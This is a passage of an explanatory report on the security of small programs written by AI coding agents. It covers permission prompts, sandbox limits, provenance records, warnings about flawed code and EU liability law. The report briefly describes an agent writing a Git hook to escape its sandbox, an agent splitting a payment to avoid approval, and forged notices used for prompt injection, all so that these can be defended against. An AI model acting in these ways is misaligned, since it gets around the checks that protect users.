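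Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so also asking a person would have blocked very few additional commands.

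Anthropic has an interest in this result, because an agent that interrupts people less is a more attractive product. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and may be more careful when they do. But judging by their settings, real users don't seem much more careful. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June, 43% of active users of the terminal version had standing rules that let, for example, any Python program run without a permission request. OpenAI warns Codex users against rules this broad, because they approve every future script whatever it does.

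Reading a request carefully may not help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the way users approved actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files (a few involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Requests to run one-off code often show only the script's name in this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that most products show the raw command, which people without technical training typically can't judge.

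Having users write rules in advance may not work better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules people wrote themselves blocked fewer out-of-scope actions than approving each action or having a model review it. A person had explicitly approved most of the out-of-scope actions. From their own interviews and survey of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

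### The program that the agent leaves behind

These defaults apply only to commands that the agent runs. If the worker double-clicks the reminder script next month, it runs outside the agent's sandbox with the worker's full rights. Even within a Claude Code session, a command that the user types usually runs outside the sandbox. When the user deletes Docker's virtual machine, everything the agent wrote in a shared project folder stays on the computer.

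The makers of coding agents have dealt with one form of this problem. Git, the most common version-control system, can automatically run small scripts called hooks, for instance when a programmer saves a change. An agent inside a sandbox could write a hook that would run with full rights the next time the programmer saved a change. Zed, another code editor with an agent, blocks its agent from writing to the folder where Git keeps its hooks. Codex and Claude Code have similar protections. The same solution won't work for the reminder script, because the worker asked the agent to leave a program behind.

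The script needs limits of its own each time it runs. The agent could write a launcher that starts the script inside a sandbox, and the worker would double-click that instead of the script. Codex already includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, although OpenAI offers it for testing. A faulty launcher would give no protection, so the worker should ask the agent to show that the script fails when it tries to open a file on the desktop.

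The invoice page would normally run on a hosting company's server, where the agent's local sandbox has no effect. A container that holds only the page and the invoices would greatly reduce the harm from a file name beginning with `../`, because there would be little else to fetch. It would not stop customers from reading each other's invoices, because the page has to be able to open all of them and the container can't identify which customer made a request.

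### A permission list for the reminder script

The reminder script does the same job every month, so its permissions fit in a short list.

| Resource | Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice spreadsheet | Reading | Changing or deleting |
| Invoice folder | Reading the files it attaches | Changing or deleting |
| Record of reminders | Adding a line for each email | Erasing earlier lines |
| Other files | Reading Python and the spreadsheet package | Everything else |
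| Network | The firm's mail service | Every other address |
| Mail account | Sending from the accounts address for one hour | Reading the inbox or changing settings |
| Other programs | None | Starting or installing any |

An agent could translate most of this list into sandbox rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles for Codex that set which folders a command may read or write and which addresses it may reach. A rule for a particular file or folder overrides a broader one, and if two rules are for the same path, the one that denies access applies. A sandbox that controls only files and connections can't enforce the rule about the inbox, so the mail service has to do that when it issues the credential.

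Python's standard mail module opens its own connection to the server, but Claude Code's sandbox carries only traffic that goes through its relay. The script would therefore fail with "Network is unreachable" even if the mail server were on the allow-list. Anthropic suggests running such programs outside the sandbox, but that would give the script the worker's full rights again. A worker who sees only the error message is unlikely to think of a better solution, which is to have the agent rewrite the script to send mail through the provider's web interface, if there is one. Those requests can use the relay.

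The one-hour credential is also less convenient than a saved password, because the worker has to sign in each month before the script can send anything. If the script runs by itself at night, another program has to store a longer-lasting credential and issue the short one.

### Harm within the limits

The next table compares what the script could do if it had a serious bug or somebody had tampered with it, with and without the permission list.

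| Possible harm | With the worker's full rights | With the permission list |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved passwords or other documents | Yes | No |
| Delete the invoices | Yes | No |
| Install a program that keeps running | Yes | No |
| Upload data to an attacker's website | Yes | No |
| Email the whole customer list to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| Send customers a false bank account number | Yes | Yes |
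| Demand payment from customers who have paid | Yes | Yes |

The last three harms use only access that the script needs. The script has to read the customer list and send email, so neither the sandbox nor the mail service would block them. A false bank account number in a genuine reminder could cost customers more than anything the restrictions prevent.

Wang and Zheng explain that a sandbox around the whole script can't solve this because a legitimate task may need all three things that are dangerous in combination: private data, a way to send it out, and text from strangers. The reminder script needs all three, because customers supply some of the names and addresses in the spreadsheet.

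Their solution is to split the task into stages with different permissions. For the reminder script, the first stage could read the spreadsheet without network access and output only a list of overdue invoice numbers. The second could send email but not open the spreadsheet. It would take each address from a customer list that the worker has checked, and put the invoice number into a fixed message. If an odd customer name made the first stage misbehave, the wrong customers might get reminders, but the first stage couldn't change the bank details or write to a stranger. The second stage would still be generated code with access to the mail account, but it would be much shorter than the whole script and so easier to review or test.

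The mail service could enforce further limits, such as refusing any recipient who isn't a customer or stopping after 30 messages a day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a similar limit on an agent that could make payments. In one attack, the agent split a large payment into small pieces that didn't need approval. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. A daily limit on reminders would be less effective, because even 30 reminders with false bank account numbers could do a lot of damage. In a busy month, it would also block legitimate reminders until the worker raised the limit.

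None of these limits would stop the script from misreading a date. The worker might notice the mistake if the script first displayed the eleven names, amounts and due dates and waited for approval. This adds another permission request, but it comes only once a month and concerns customers the worker knows.

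## Recording how code was made and warning its owners

A year after the agent wrote the invoice page, a security researcher might discover that the same model often writes insecure code for file downloads. No scanner could match the page to an advisory, so the worker would hear about the problem only if something else, such as a provenance record, connected the page to the discovery. A provenance record describes what produced a piece of code, from what inputs and when. Software companies already keep such records for the programs they publish.

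### What records of published software prove

A **software bill of materials** lists a program's components, so when a flaw like the one in React becomes public, an organisation can search its lists instead of inspecting every program. The list for the reminder script would include the spreadsheet package but nothing useful about the sixty lines the agent wrote.

An **attestation** is a signed statement about how someone made or checked a piece of software. The in-toto project maintains a widely used format for attestations. Each one identifies a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character changes. It also contains a claim about that exact file, such as which source code a build service made it from or which tests it passed.

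**Sigstore** is a free service that lets people sign files without having to protect a secret key for years. Signers log in with an email account or through a build service, receive a certificate that expires after about ten minutes, and sign the file. Sigstore then adds an entry to a public log, so anyone can check who signed the file and when.

**SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a Build track with four levels, which grade how far people can rely on a record of a build. L0 has no requirements, and L1 requires a record of how the package was built. At L2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. L3 requires a hardened service that also protects against tampering during the build.

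All of these help to establish where software came from, not whether it is safe. The poisoned version of keyv that spread the ChainDrop worm had a valid signed record of its build.

They also fit one-off code poorly. SLSA intends L0 for test builds that people make and run on the same machine, and the reminder script is close to that case. The higher levels mainly guard against somebody altering the software on its way to the user, but the script never leaves the worker's laptop.

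A hash is too specific to serve as a warning. If a researcher published the hash of a flawed reminder script, it would match only that file. Another office that gave the same model the same request would probably get different code, with a different hash and perhaps the same flaw. With ordinary software, a reviewer can sometimes check a build record by repeating the build and comparing the results. Repeating a request to a model proves little, because the code will probably differ even if the record is accurate.

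### Labels in a project's history

The simplest way to mark AI-written code is a line in the commit message, such as one naming Claude as co-author. In early 2026 the Linux kernel began asking contributors for an `Assisted-by` tag naming the agent and model version. Corbet (2026), in *Re: coding-assistants*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, recalled two reasons for including the model. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, or if a model proved to have "an inclination toward specific types of security issues". Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, would not guess whether either use would prove practical.

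The tag was never used consistently enough to test this. Corbet counted it on 706 commits in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, the share was about 10% of 18,533 commits, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed actual AI use was much higher. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. Corbet noted later in July that at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches. One complaint was that the tags gave AI companies free advertising.

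Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, at first wanted to keep the tag. In a July discussion (Stoakes, *Re: Documentation*, 2026), he wrote that he reviewed a patch differently when he knew a model had helped with it. By October he supported dropping the requirement, and the current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has a section on attribution. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That helps whoever is reviewing the patch at the time, but someone looking for one model's work two years later would have to search through old emails.

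Labels can be missing even when nobody has a reason to leave them out. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models wrote all the formal code, yet only 788 of its 2,778 commits (28.4%) carried any sign of an agent. In the early months, agents ran on the researchers' own computers, which were set up to commit under the researchers' names.

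Most surveys can't measure completeness this directly because they have no record of which unlabelled commits came from a model. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that, of 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool, 31% explicitly credited it. That figure isn't a disclosure rate, because many of the other commits had messages like "add Copilot support", which don't necessarily mean that AI wrote anything.

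A developer can delete the label that marks a commit as AI-written by editing the commit message. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concludes that software for detecting AI-written commits can suggest which to review but can't restore the missing information. It urges the makers of agents to record that information when the commit is made. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, calls for a standard label for the same reason.

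Better labels would still miss most of the code discussed here. A commit label requires version control, which the worker's invoice folder probably doesn't have.

### Session logs and tracing tools

Unlike a label, an agent's session log can include the user's requests, the files the agent read and the commands it ran, but it is hard to search. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions with 102,233 log entries, or about 2,300 per session. In 24 pairs of sessions, the later one reused something from the earlier one. A search for sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs, because people usually came back to the work later. Similarly, the faulty line in the invoice page came from a session a month earlier, so a tool would have to compare file contents to find the connection.

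Several tools now link lines of code to the conversations that produced them. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format. Its records list ranges of lines in each file and mark each range as written by a human, an AI, both or an unknown author. They can also name the model, link to the conversation and include a hash of the lines, so that a tool can still recognise them after they move. But many of these fields are optional, so a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time. The format leaves storage to each tool and doesn't cover the quality of the code or who legally owns it. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from a few teams (*Agent Trace*, 2026).

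The existing tools make different choices about storage and proof:

- Git AI has agents report which lines they wrote, instead of guessing from the style of the code, and works offline.
- agentdiff also signs each record. The signature shows that nobody has changed the record since, but not that it was true when the user's own computer signed it.
- agent-trace CLI saves records in the user's home folder. If the worker copied the reminder script to a colleague's computer, the record would stay behind.

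The request that triggers a change often explains little, since it may be just "go ahead". *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups it with the earlier messages in which the user and agent planned the change. For Claude Code and Codex, the tool includes up to five earlier requests that changed no files. It saves snapshots of the project before and after the agent's edits to separate the agent's changes from the user's. The agent's lines still count as its own if the user later changes a few names or the formatting, but not after a major rewrite. Of 24 people who saw screenshots of the tool, 21 thought it clearly showed what the developer had intended. None of them used it, and most had little professional experience.

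Two other proposals go further. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines the record of who wrote which code with a full record of the session. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that has no official standing. *TraceCoder* (2026) proposes a database that stores each piece of code with the failed tests that led the agent to change it. A later reviewer could then see why a strange-looking check is there before deciding whether to delete it.

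These projects mainly serve programmers, and several rely on Git. People who don't program would need the agent to create and save the record without being asked.

### A record for the reminder script

The table shows what such a record might contain, using invented entries. No format described above requires all of these fields, but Agent Trace allows additional ones.

| Field | Entry | What someone could do with it later | What it reveals |
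|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, 3 November 2026 | Find programs by a model with a known bad habit | Which AI service the office uses |
| Request | "Email everyone who hasn't paid their invoice" | Compare what the script does with what the worker wanted | The firm's affairs, and anything else the worker typed |
| Files read | The invoice spreadsheet and the package's installation guide | Trace a planted instruction or a flaw copied from older code | Customers' names, if file names contain them |
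| Packages | The spreadsheet package and its version | Match ordinary advisories | Known flaws that an attacker could try |
| Features | Reads a spreadsheet, attaches files, sends email; takes no requests from the internet | Match warnings about how models write a feature | Possible ways to attack the script |
| Checks run | Six functional tests passed; no attack tests | Repeat the tests, or find programs that nobody has attacked | What nobody has checked |
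| Permissions | Read invoices; send from the accounts address | Judge how much harm a flaw could do | Where the valuable data is |
| Owner | The worker's name and email address | Warn a person who can act | Whom to target with a deceptive message |
| Hash | A code calculated from the finished script | See whether anyone has changed the script since | Almost nothing |

When the agent adds the web page, it should create a new record, with "sends files to visitors, who choose the file name" added to the features field. A record that listed only the model and the packages would hardly change, even though the program had become much more dangerous.

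Such a record may be more sensitive than the script. An attacker who obtained it would learn what data the script can reach, which checks nobody ran and whom to send a false warning. The record may also contain a customer's complaint that the worker pasted into the request to explain what went wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a study of rules for coding agents, could not release its session transcripts because the project contained private personal records.

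Some respondents to Albu and colleagues' survey worried that companies would use traces to monitor their developers. A manager could read every question an employee had asked the agent, including embarrassing ones. Tracybot removes files that the developer never committed before it shares a record, but everyone who downloads the project can still see the conversations. Signing with Sigstore would also permanently show the employee's email address in a public log.

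One compromise is to keep the full record on the worker's computer and share only the fields needed for a warning, or share nothing and do the matching locally. Replacing file names with hashes gives limited privacy, because someone who suspects that a file is called `smith-divorce.pdf` can hash that name and compare. Deleting the request protects privacy better, but then nobody can later check whether the program does what the worker asked for.

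Much of this information already exists outside the worker's control. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that many AI companies store chat histories. Users could in principle recover a lost transcript if the company were willing to share it. The company could also search those histories for customers who had asked for a risky feature, and warn them. Those customers might welcome the warning but dislike that the company had searched their chats.

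### A warning about a pattern

Suppose a researcher has one model write 200 small websites on which customers can download documents. On 80 of them, a visitor can open someone else's document by changing its name in the address. The researcher publishes a notice with the following contents:

- **Model:** the versions tested, and the share of websites with the flaw (80 of 200).
- **Feature:** a page that chooses a file by a name in the web address.
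- **Test:** on a copy with invented customers, request another customer's document, then a file outside the folder. The page must refuse both, and each customer must still be able to open their own documents.
- **Repair:** identify the visitor, check that the document belongs to them, and refuse any file outside the folder.

The worker's coding agent downloads the notice and searches the records on the laptop for programs with that feature. It finds the invoice page, runs the test on a copy of the page and opens another customer's bill. It then tells the worker, in plain language, that customers can read each other's bills, and offers to fix the page.

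This scheme is a thought experiment that combines existing methods, not a published proposal. Corbet's second reason for recording the model comes closest to the scheme's purpose. The table shows which steps people can already do.

| Step | What exists today | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern | The tables of features and flaws by Kordonsky and colleagues; Invicti's list of repeated keys | Researchers, security companies, the model's maker |
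| Publish it with a test | Rules for code scanners, but no well-known database of models' habits | A security agency, a non-profit, the model's maker |
| Search owners' records | Dependency scanners, for packages only | The coding agent, or the company that hosts the program |
| Test each match | Coding agents that attack a copy | The coding agent, in a sandbox |
| Repair and test again | Coding agents, with varying success | The coding agent, once the owner agrees |

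CVE-2025-48757, the flaw that exposed data on many sites built with Lovable, is a partial precedent. The sites were separate programs, but the CVE number could refer to Lovable, the service that generated them. A flaw that recurs in a general-purpose model's code is harder to track this way, because people use the model through many tools and run the code anywhere.

A search can use the source code as well as the records. Kordonsky and colleagues built a program that infers a feature from clues in the source code, such as function names, web addresses like `/checkout`, and libraries. They ran it on attacker-generated code to build their tables, but an owner's tool could use the same method on a program that has no record. The record would mainly save time and supply facts that the code doesn't contain, such as who owns the program.

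Knowing which model wrote a program helps the search less than one might expect, because tables made for one model still predicted most of the same scanner findings in another model's programs. It would therefore make sense to search every program for the feature and test the named model's programs first.

The share of flawed programs that such a warning repairs is roughly

*s* = *m* × *t* × *f*

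where *m* is the share that the search finds, *t* the chance that the test exposes the flaw, and *f* the chance that the repair works. Imagine 1,000 websites with the risky feature, 400 of them flawed, and set *t* and *f* at 90% each. If the tools rely on records and only 28% of the programs have one, as with the labels in the mathematics project, the warning repairs about 91 of the 400. If agents save records by default and 95% survive, it repairs about 308. The values of *t* and *f* are guesses, but missing records would clearly limit the scheme much more than a slightly imperfect test.

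Repairing a program is usually safer than generating it again from the original request. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on reintroducing flaws, a short request brought the old flaw back in about a quarter of runs. A new version might also lose small changes that the worker relies on. The Linux kernel instructions for AI bug fixing give a good order for repairs, which is to demonstrate the bug, write a fix, repeat the demonstration, and discard any fix that fails. They also recommend writing the fix in the same session in which the model found the bug, because it still has the relevant context.

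An agent can't repair the invoice page until the worker chooses whether customers will use passwords or secret links. An agent that didn't ask might refuse every request, which would fail the part of the test in which customers open their own bills.

### Who would issue warnings, and how attackers could use them

The company that makes a coding agent is in the best position to deliver warnings, because its software is already on the user's computer and receives updates. But if the company also makes the model, it may not want to publicise the mistakes its model tends to make. An independent organisation could run the database instead. Each agent could download the whole database and check the worker's records against it locally, much as antivirus programs check files, so nobody outside the office would need to see those records.

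Attackers would read the list too, and they wouldn't need records to find targets. They could look for websites that offer documents for download and try the test included in the notice. A public exploit for the React flaw was circulating within about 30 hours, and each one-off program would need its own repair. Publication could therefore increase the danger to owners whose tools never found a match.

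Secrecy would not protect them for long if the pattern is common, because an attacker could easily repeat the work of Kordonsky and colleagues. A sensible publisher would therefore do as the React team did and, before releasing the details, warn the companies that can act. Hosting companies could temporarily block any request containing `../`, but they couldn't block requests for other people's invoices. Agents could start repairing programs before the announcement, but only for owners who still use the agents. Someone who built a page in March and hasn't opened the agent since would get no warning from it.

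Publicly disclosing a flaw in an office script is less risky because most strangers can't reach the script, but an attacker could still get ideas from a notice about specially written customer names.

A false notice could do more harm than a real one. Thousands of agents would read it, and it would give them a test to run and a change to make, which is all an attacker needs for prompt injection. Agents should therefore accept notices only from known publishers, run the tests in a sandbox without real data, and show the owner any repair before making it. Sigstore and in-toto would suit signing notices better than they suit the reminder script, because every owner would receive the same notice and could check its signature.

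## Who is responsible for code nobody else has seen

Suppose the invoice page has been online for two months when a customer changes the number in the web address, reads forty other people's bills and tells those people about it. If the employer is in the European Union, it is responsible for nearly everything they are owed, and the company whose model wrote the flaw probably owes them nothing.

Three EU laws matter here, and they treat a one-off program differently depending on who uses it and whose data it handles.

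| Law | Only its maker uses the program | It handles other people's data | Its maker gives or sells it to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force | No duties for purely private use | Protect the data and report leaks | Duties fall mainly on whoever runs each copy |
| Product Liability Directive, for products from 9 December 2026 | Covers business use, but only for certain kinds of harm | The same; a leak alone doesn't count | Covers commercial supply, even free of charge |
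| Cyber Resilience Act, partly in force | Not covered | Not covered if the program stays in-house | Covers commercial supply of software that people install |

### What each party owes after the leak

**The employer** is the controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to use the customers' data. It must protect the data in proportion to the risk, whether a person or a model wrote the program. Once it learns of the leak, it has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, for instance because fraudsters could misuse the bills, it must also tell the customers. Customers can claim compensation, including for distress, and the authority can fine the firm.

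The employer, as the data controller, also has to prove that its precautions were adequate. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that controllers bear this burden, but that a leak alone doesn't show that the precautions were inadequate. A firm that never had anyone test the page would struggle to prove its case. Not knowing that the page existed would be a poor excuse, since controllers must also make sure that staff handle personal data only as instructed.

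The worker usually owes the customers nothing under the GDPR, because staff who act for their employer aren't controllers. The employer could discipline the worker and perhaps recover some of its losses from the worker, though German courts, for example, don't let employers recover from staff who were only slightly careless. A self-employed person who built the same page would have all the employer's duties.

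The hosting company is a processor because it stores the data on the employer's behalf. It must secure its own systems and tell the employer about any leak it discovers, but it has no general duty to inspect its customers' programs for missing rules.

**The model provider** may have processed some of the data too, because the spreadsheet's contents probably went to its servers when the agent opened the file. If the worker used a personal account, without the contract that the GDPR requires between a controller and a processor, the employer may have to answer for that as well. But the page leaked the bills later, on the host's server, without using the model. The GDPR puts no duties on a company merely for supplying the tool that wrote a program. Its preamble says only that software producers should be "encouraged" to consider data protection.

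These duties may become lighter. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR and to rules on reporting cyber incidents. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the position includes longer deadlines and a review of which leaks firms must report, but that no duty had changed yet. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

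The UK kept the GDPR's main duties after leaving the EU, including the 72-hour deadline. The United States has no equivalent national law, but the result for the employer is similar. *Vibe coding, Real liability*, from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, warns business owners that organisations remain responsible for the personal information they collect, whoever or whatever wrote the application. Every state requires firms to tell people about certain leaks. Many of these laws cover only sensitive details such as social security numbers, so a leak of names and amounts owed might not count. A clinic's booking system could also fall under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA.

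### Why product liability doesn't cover the leak

A customer might prefer to claim against the maker of the defective program. The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly includes software. A security vulnerability can make a program defective, and the manufacturer remains liable even if a hacker also contributed to the harm.

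The invoice page could well be a product under these rules. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product "for their own use". Such a manufacturer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, but the first use of a product in a commercial activity counts as putting it into service. So a firm that runs its own program can be liable as the manufacturer even if no one else has a copy, while a person who sorts family photographs with a script at home can't be.

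The customers would have difficulty claiming under the directive because of the kind of harm they suffered. It compensates people for death and injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The European Parliament and Council explain in its recitals that a data leak is not the same as destroyed data, and that neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss creates a claim by itself. A customer who paid a fraudster after the leak would therefore have no claim under the directive, but a patient who received the wrong treatment because a clinic's program mixed up two records could have one. If leaked health records caused a medically recognised psychological illness, a court would have to decide whether that was an injury or only the result of a breach of privacy.

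The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an invoice page that went online a week earlier would come under the old ones. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, people there usually can't rely on the directive against a private company. Some states are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

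### Code that only its maker uses

Nobody has to meet a security standard before running a private script or an ordinary office tool. The European Parliament and Council's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements only for software supplied to others in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) say that the act does not cover products made for one's own use. The law firm CMS gives the example of software that a company's IT team builds for internal use only.

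Someone who makes code for their own use may still have a claim against somebody else. Suppose a coding agent, while tidying a home computer, runs a script that permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. The directive treats the agent as a product and its provider as the manufacturer. The owner could claim the cost of recovering the photographs, even if the provider's terms excluded liability. A court could reduce the payment if the owner was also at fault, perhaps for switching off the permission checks. If a free backup existed, there might be no loss to compensate. A firm that lost its business invoices in the same way would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim and data used for work doesn't count.

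Liability is less clear if the agent only writes the script and the owner runs it a month later. The directive's recitals describe "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. A provider could argue that it supplied only text, like the publisher of a programming book. The owner could reply that the agent was sold as a tool for making working programs and was defective because it made a destructive one. No court has yet had the chance to decide this.

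### Code given or sold to others

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply to each product, whether the manufacturer makes it "as an individual unit or in series". So a freelancer who has a model write a stock-control program for one shop, and sells it for installation on the shop's computer, is its manufacturer. For a program tailor-made for one business, the act lets the seller and the customer agree on different default settings or on charging for security updates, but the freelancer's other duties still apply.

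Only some of these duties are in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Lawfare lists them as secure design, risk assessments, and security updates for at least five years. The update period can be shorter if people will use the product for less time.

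The freelancer can't pass these duties to the model's maker. Under the act, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The act very likely covers a coding agent that people install on their computers, so the agent's maker has to secure the agent. But that doesn't make the maker the manufacturer of every program the agent writes.

Whether the act covers a program also depends on the program's form. The European Commission issued guidance on the act in July, which its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes as non-binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the Commission's view that an app people download and install is a covered product, while a web application they reach only through a browser usually isn't. This is a second reason the invoice page is outside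 the act. A phone app for viewing invoices could have the same flaw as the page, but it would probably be covered, even if the worker's firm offered it to customers for free. The service that fetches the invoices would probably be covered too, because the app couldn't work without it.

Programs that their makers supplied before December 2027 are exempt from the act's main duties unless a later change substantially modifies them. The recitals give the example of adding a new input element to an application, which requires the manufacturer to check the input properly. The worker made a similar change by turning a script that read a spreadsheet into a page that accepts requests from strangers, but no law required another review.

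Januschewsky, who runs a small communications business in Austria, builds tools for his own use with Claude Code and plans to start testing RockerMail, his first app for other people, in mid-December. He argues that the new liability rules matter more to small firms that build software than the EU's AI Act does. Once its main duties begin, the Cyber Resilience Act will allow unfinished software that its maker clearly labels as a test version. The liability rules have no such exception, and they cover software supplied for free if the activity is commercial. Both sets of rules exclude open-source software shared outside a commercial activity, so a worker who posts the reminder script online for free has few duties under either.

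The UK's product-security law, in force since 2024, covers connected consumer devices such as smart doorbells but not stand-alone programs. It is still unclear whether the UK's 1987 product liability law covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began reviewing that law in 2025. According to Lawfare, the United States has no general product-security law for software, only rules for particular sectors and ordinary liability claims. American buyers of custom software therefore depend heavily on the security terms in their contracts.

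### What the providers' terms promise

Model providers' terms leave checking to the user. Under OpenAI's consumer terms from late 2024, users were responsible for evaluating output for accuracy and suitability before using it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025 gave its customers the same responsibility. Both companies let users own the code, offered no general guarantee of quality, and capped their own liability. OpenAI's consumer cap was the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid over the previous year, although European consumer law limits how far such clauses can go.

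Business customers get an indemnity, which is a promise to defend them and pay if somebody else sues. In the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered businesses in 2025, the indemnity for output covered claims that the output infringed intellectual property, such as copyright or patents. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment of 2023 is similar. If the invoice page had copied a competitor's code, the AI company might have defended the employer. The employer had no comparable protection against claims that the page let customers read each other's bills. These terms change often, so a firm would have to check its current contract.

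Insurers and lawyers can estimate the cost of a copyright claim, and providers can lower the risk by filtering out long copied passages. A promise about security would be harder to price, because the damage depends on what the customer does with the code. The same line of code that opens a file could cause no loss in the reminder script and a large loss in a clinic's booking system.

Companies that offer other kinds of agents divide the risk in a similar way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new directive would not change that, because it makes sellers of agents liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

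### Who should answer for the leak

People tend to blame whoever is closest to the code. TechRadar's *One in five security breaches now thought to be caused by AI-written code* describes a survey by the security company Aikido in which 53% said security teams get the blame when AI-written code goes wrong, and 45% said developers do. The worker's office has no security team and no developers.

According to McDonald Hopkins and the providers' terms, **the person or firm that runs the code** is responsible. Only the employer knew that the invoices were private, and only it could decide to put them online. It also gained from the page. If somebody else were liable for a leak, the employer would have less reason to ask whether the page was worth the risk. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (ploeh blog, 2026), a programmer doesn't expect to use unsupervised coding agents for anything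 important, because being unaware of the code seems fundamentally risky. But this argument works best for people who could have read the code. The worker had tested the page in the obvious way, and it had worked.

**The provider** is arguably more responsible when its model makes the same mistake for many people. Each office sees one flaw, but the provider can find the pattern by testing its model on thousands of requests. Some European politicians want AI companies to bear more of the risk. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some claims over AI easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Parliament's centrist groups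 disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would excuse for being innovative.

The charger comparison suits a repeated flaw better than a single one, because a factory that makes a million chargers to one design can fix the design. The directive's recitals allow a court to treat a charger as defective because others from the same production series were. A thousand programs that a model wrote separately are probably not a production series, but the model is a single product that its maker can test and change. However, the provider doesn't know what each user will do with the code. If it had to pay for every leak, it might stop its model from writing any code that touches customer data, or add so many warnings to each program that users would soon stop reading them.

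American proposals so far mostly address misuse of AI, which the invoice page did not involve. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, such as cyberattacks by AI agents. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 came closer to covering cases like the invoice page. It proposed moving liability for insecure software from end users towards the companies best able to prevent harm, but Congress did not turn that into a general law.

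**The platform** may be in the best position to protect users' data when one service writes the program, supplies the database and puts the result online. Lovable is such a service. The public record for CVE-2025-48757, a flaw in sites built with Lovable, names Lovable as the affected product. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry because, the company says, each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Lovable has a point, since only the customer knows which data should be public. But a service whose users can't read code could keep every table private until the customer chooses otherwise. An ordinary hosting company has much less control, because it receives a finished program and can't easily tell which files are private.

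### Who could have prevented the leak most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. An example with invented numbers shows how this might work here. Suppose 1,000 offices ask the same agent for an invoice page and 400 of the pages have the flaw. One in ten of those leaks, at an average cost of €5,000. The expected loss is

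400 × 0.1 × €5,000 = €200,000,

or €200 per office.

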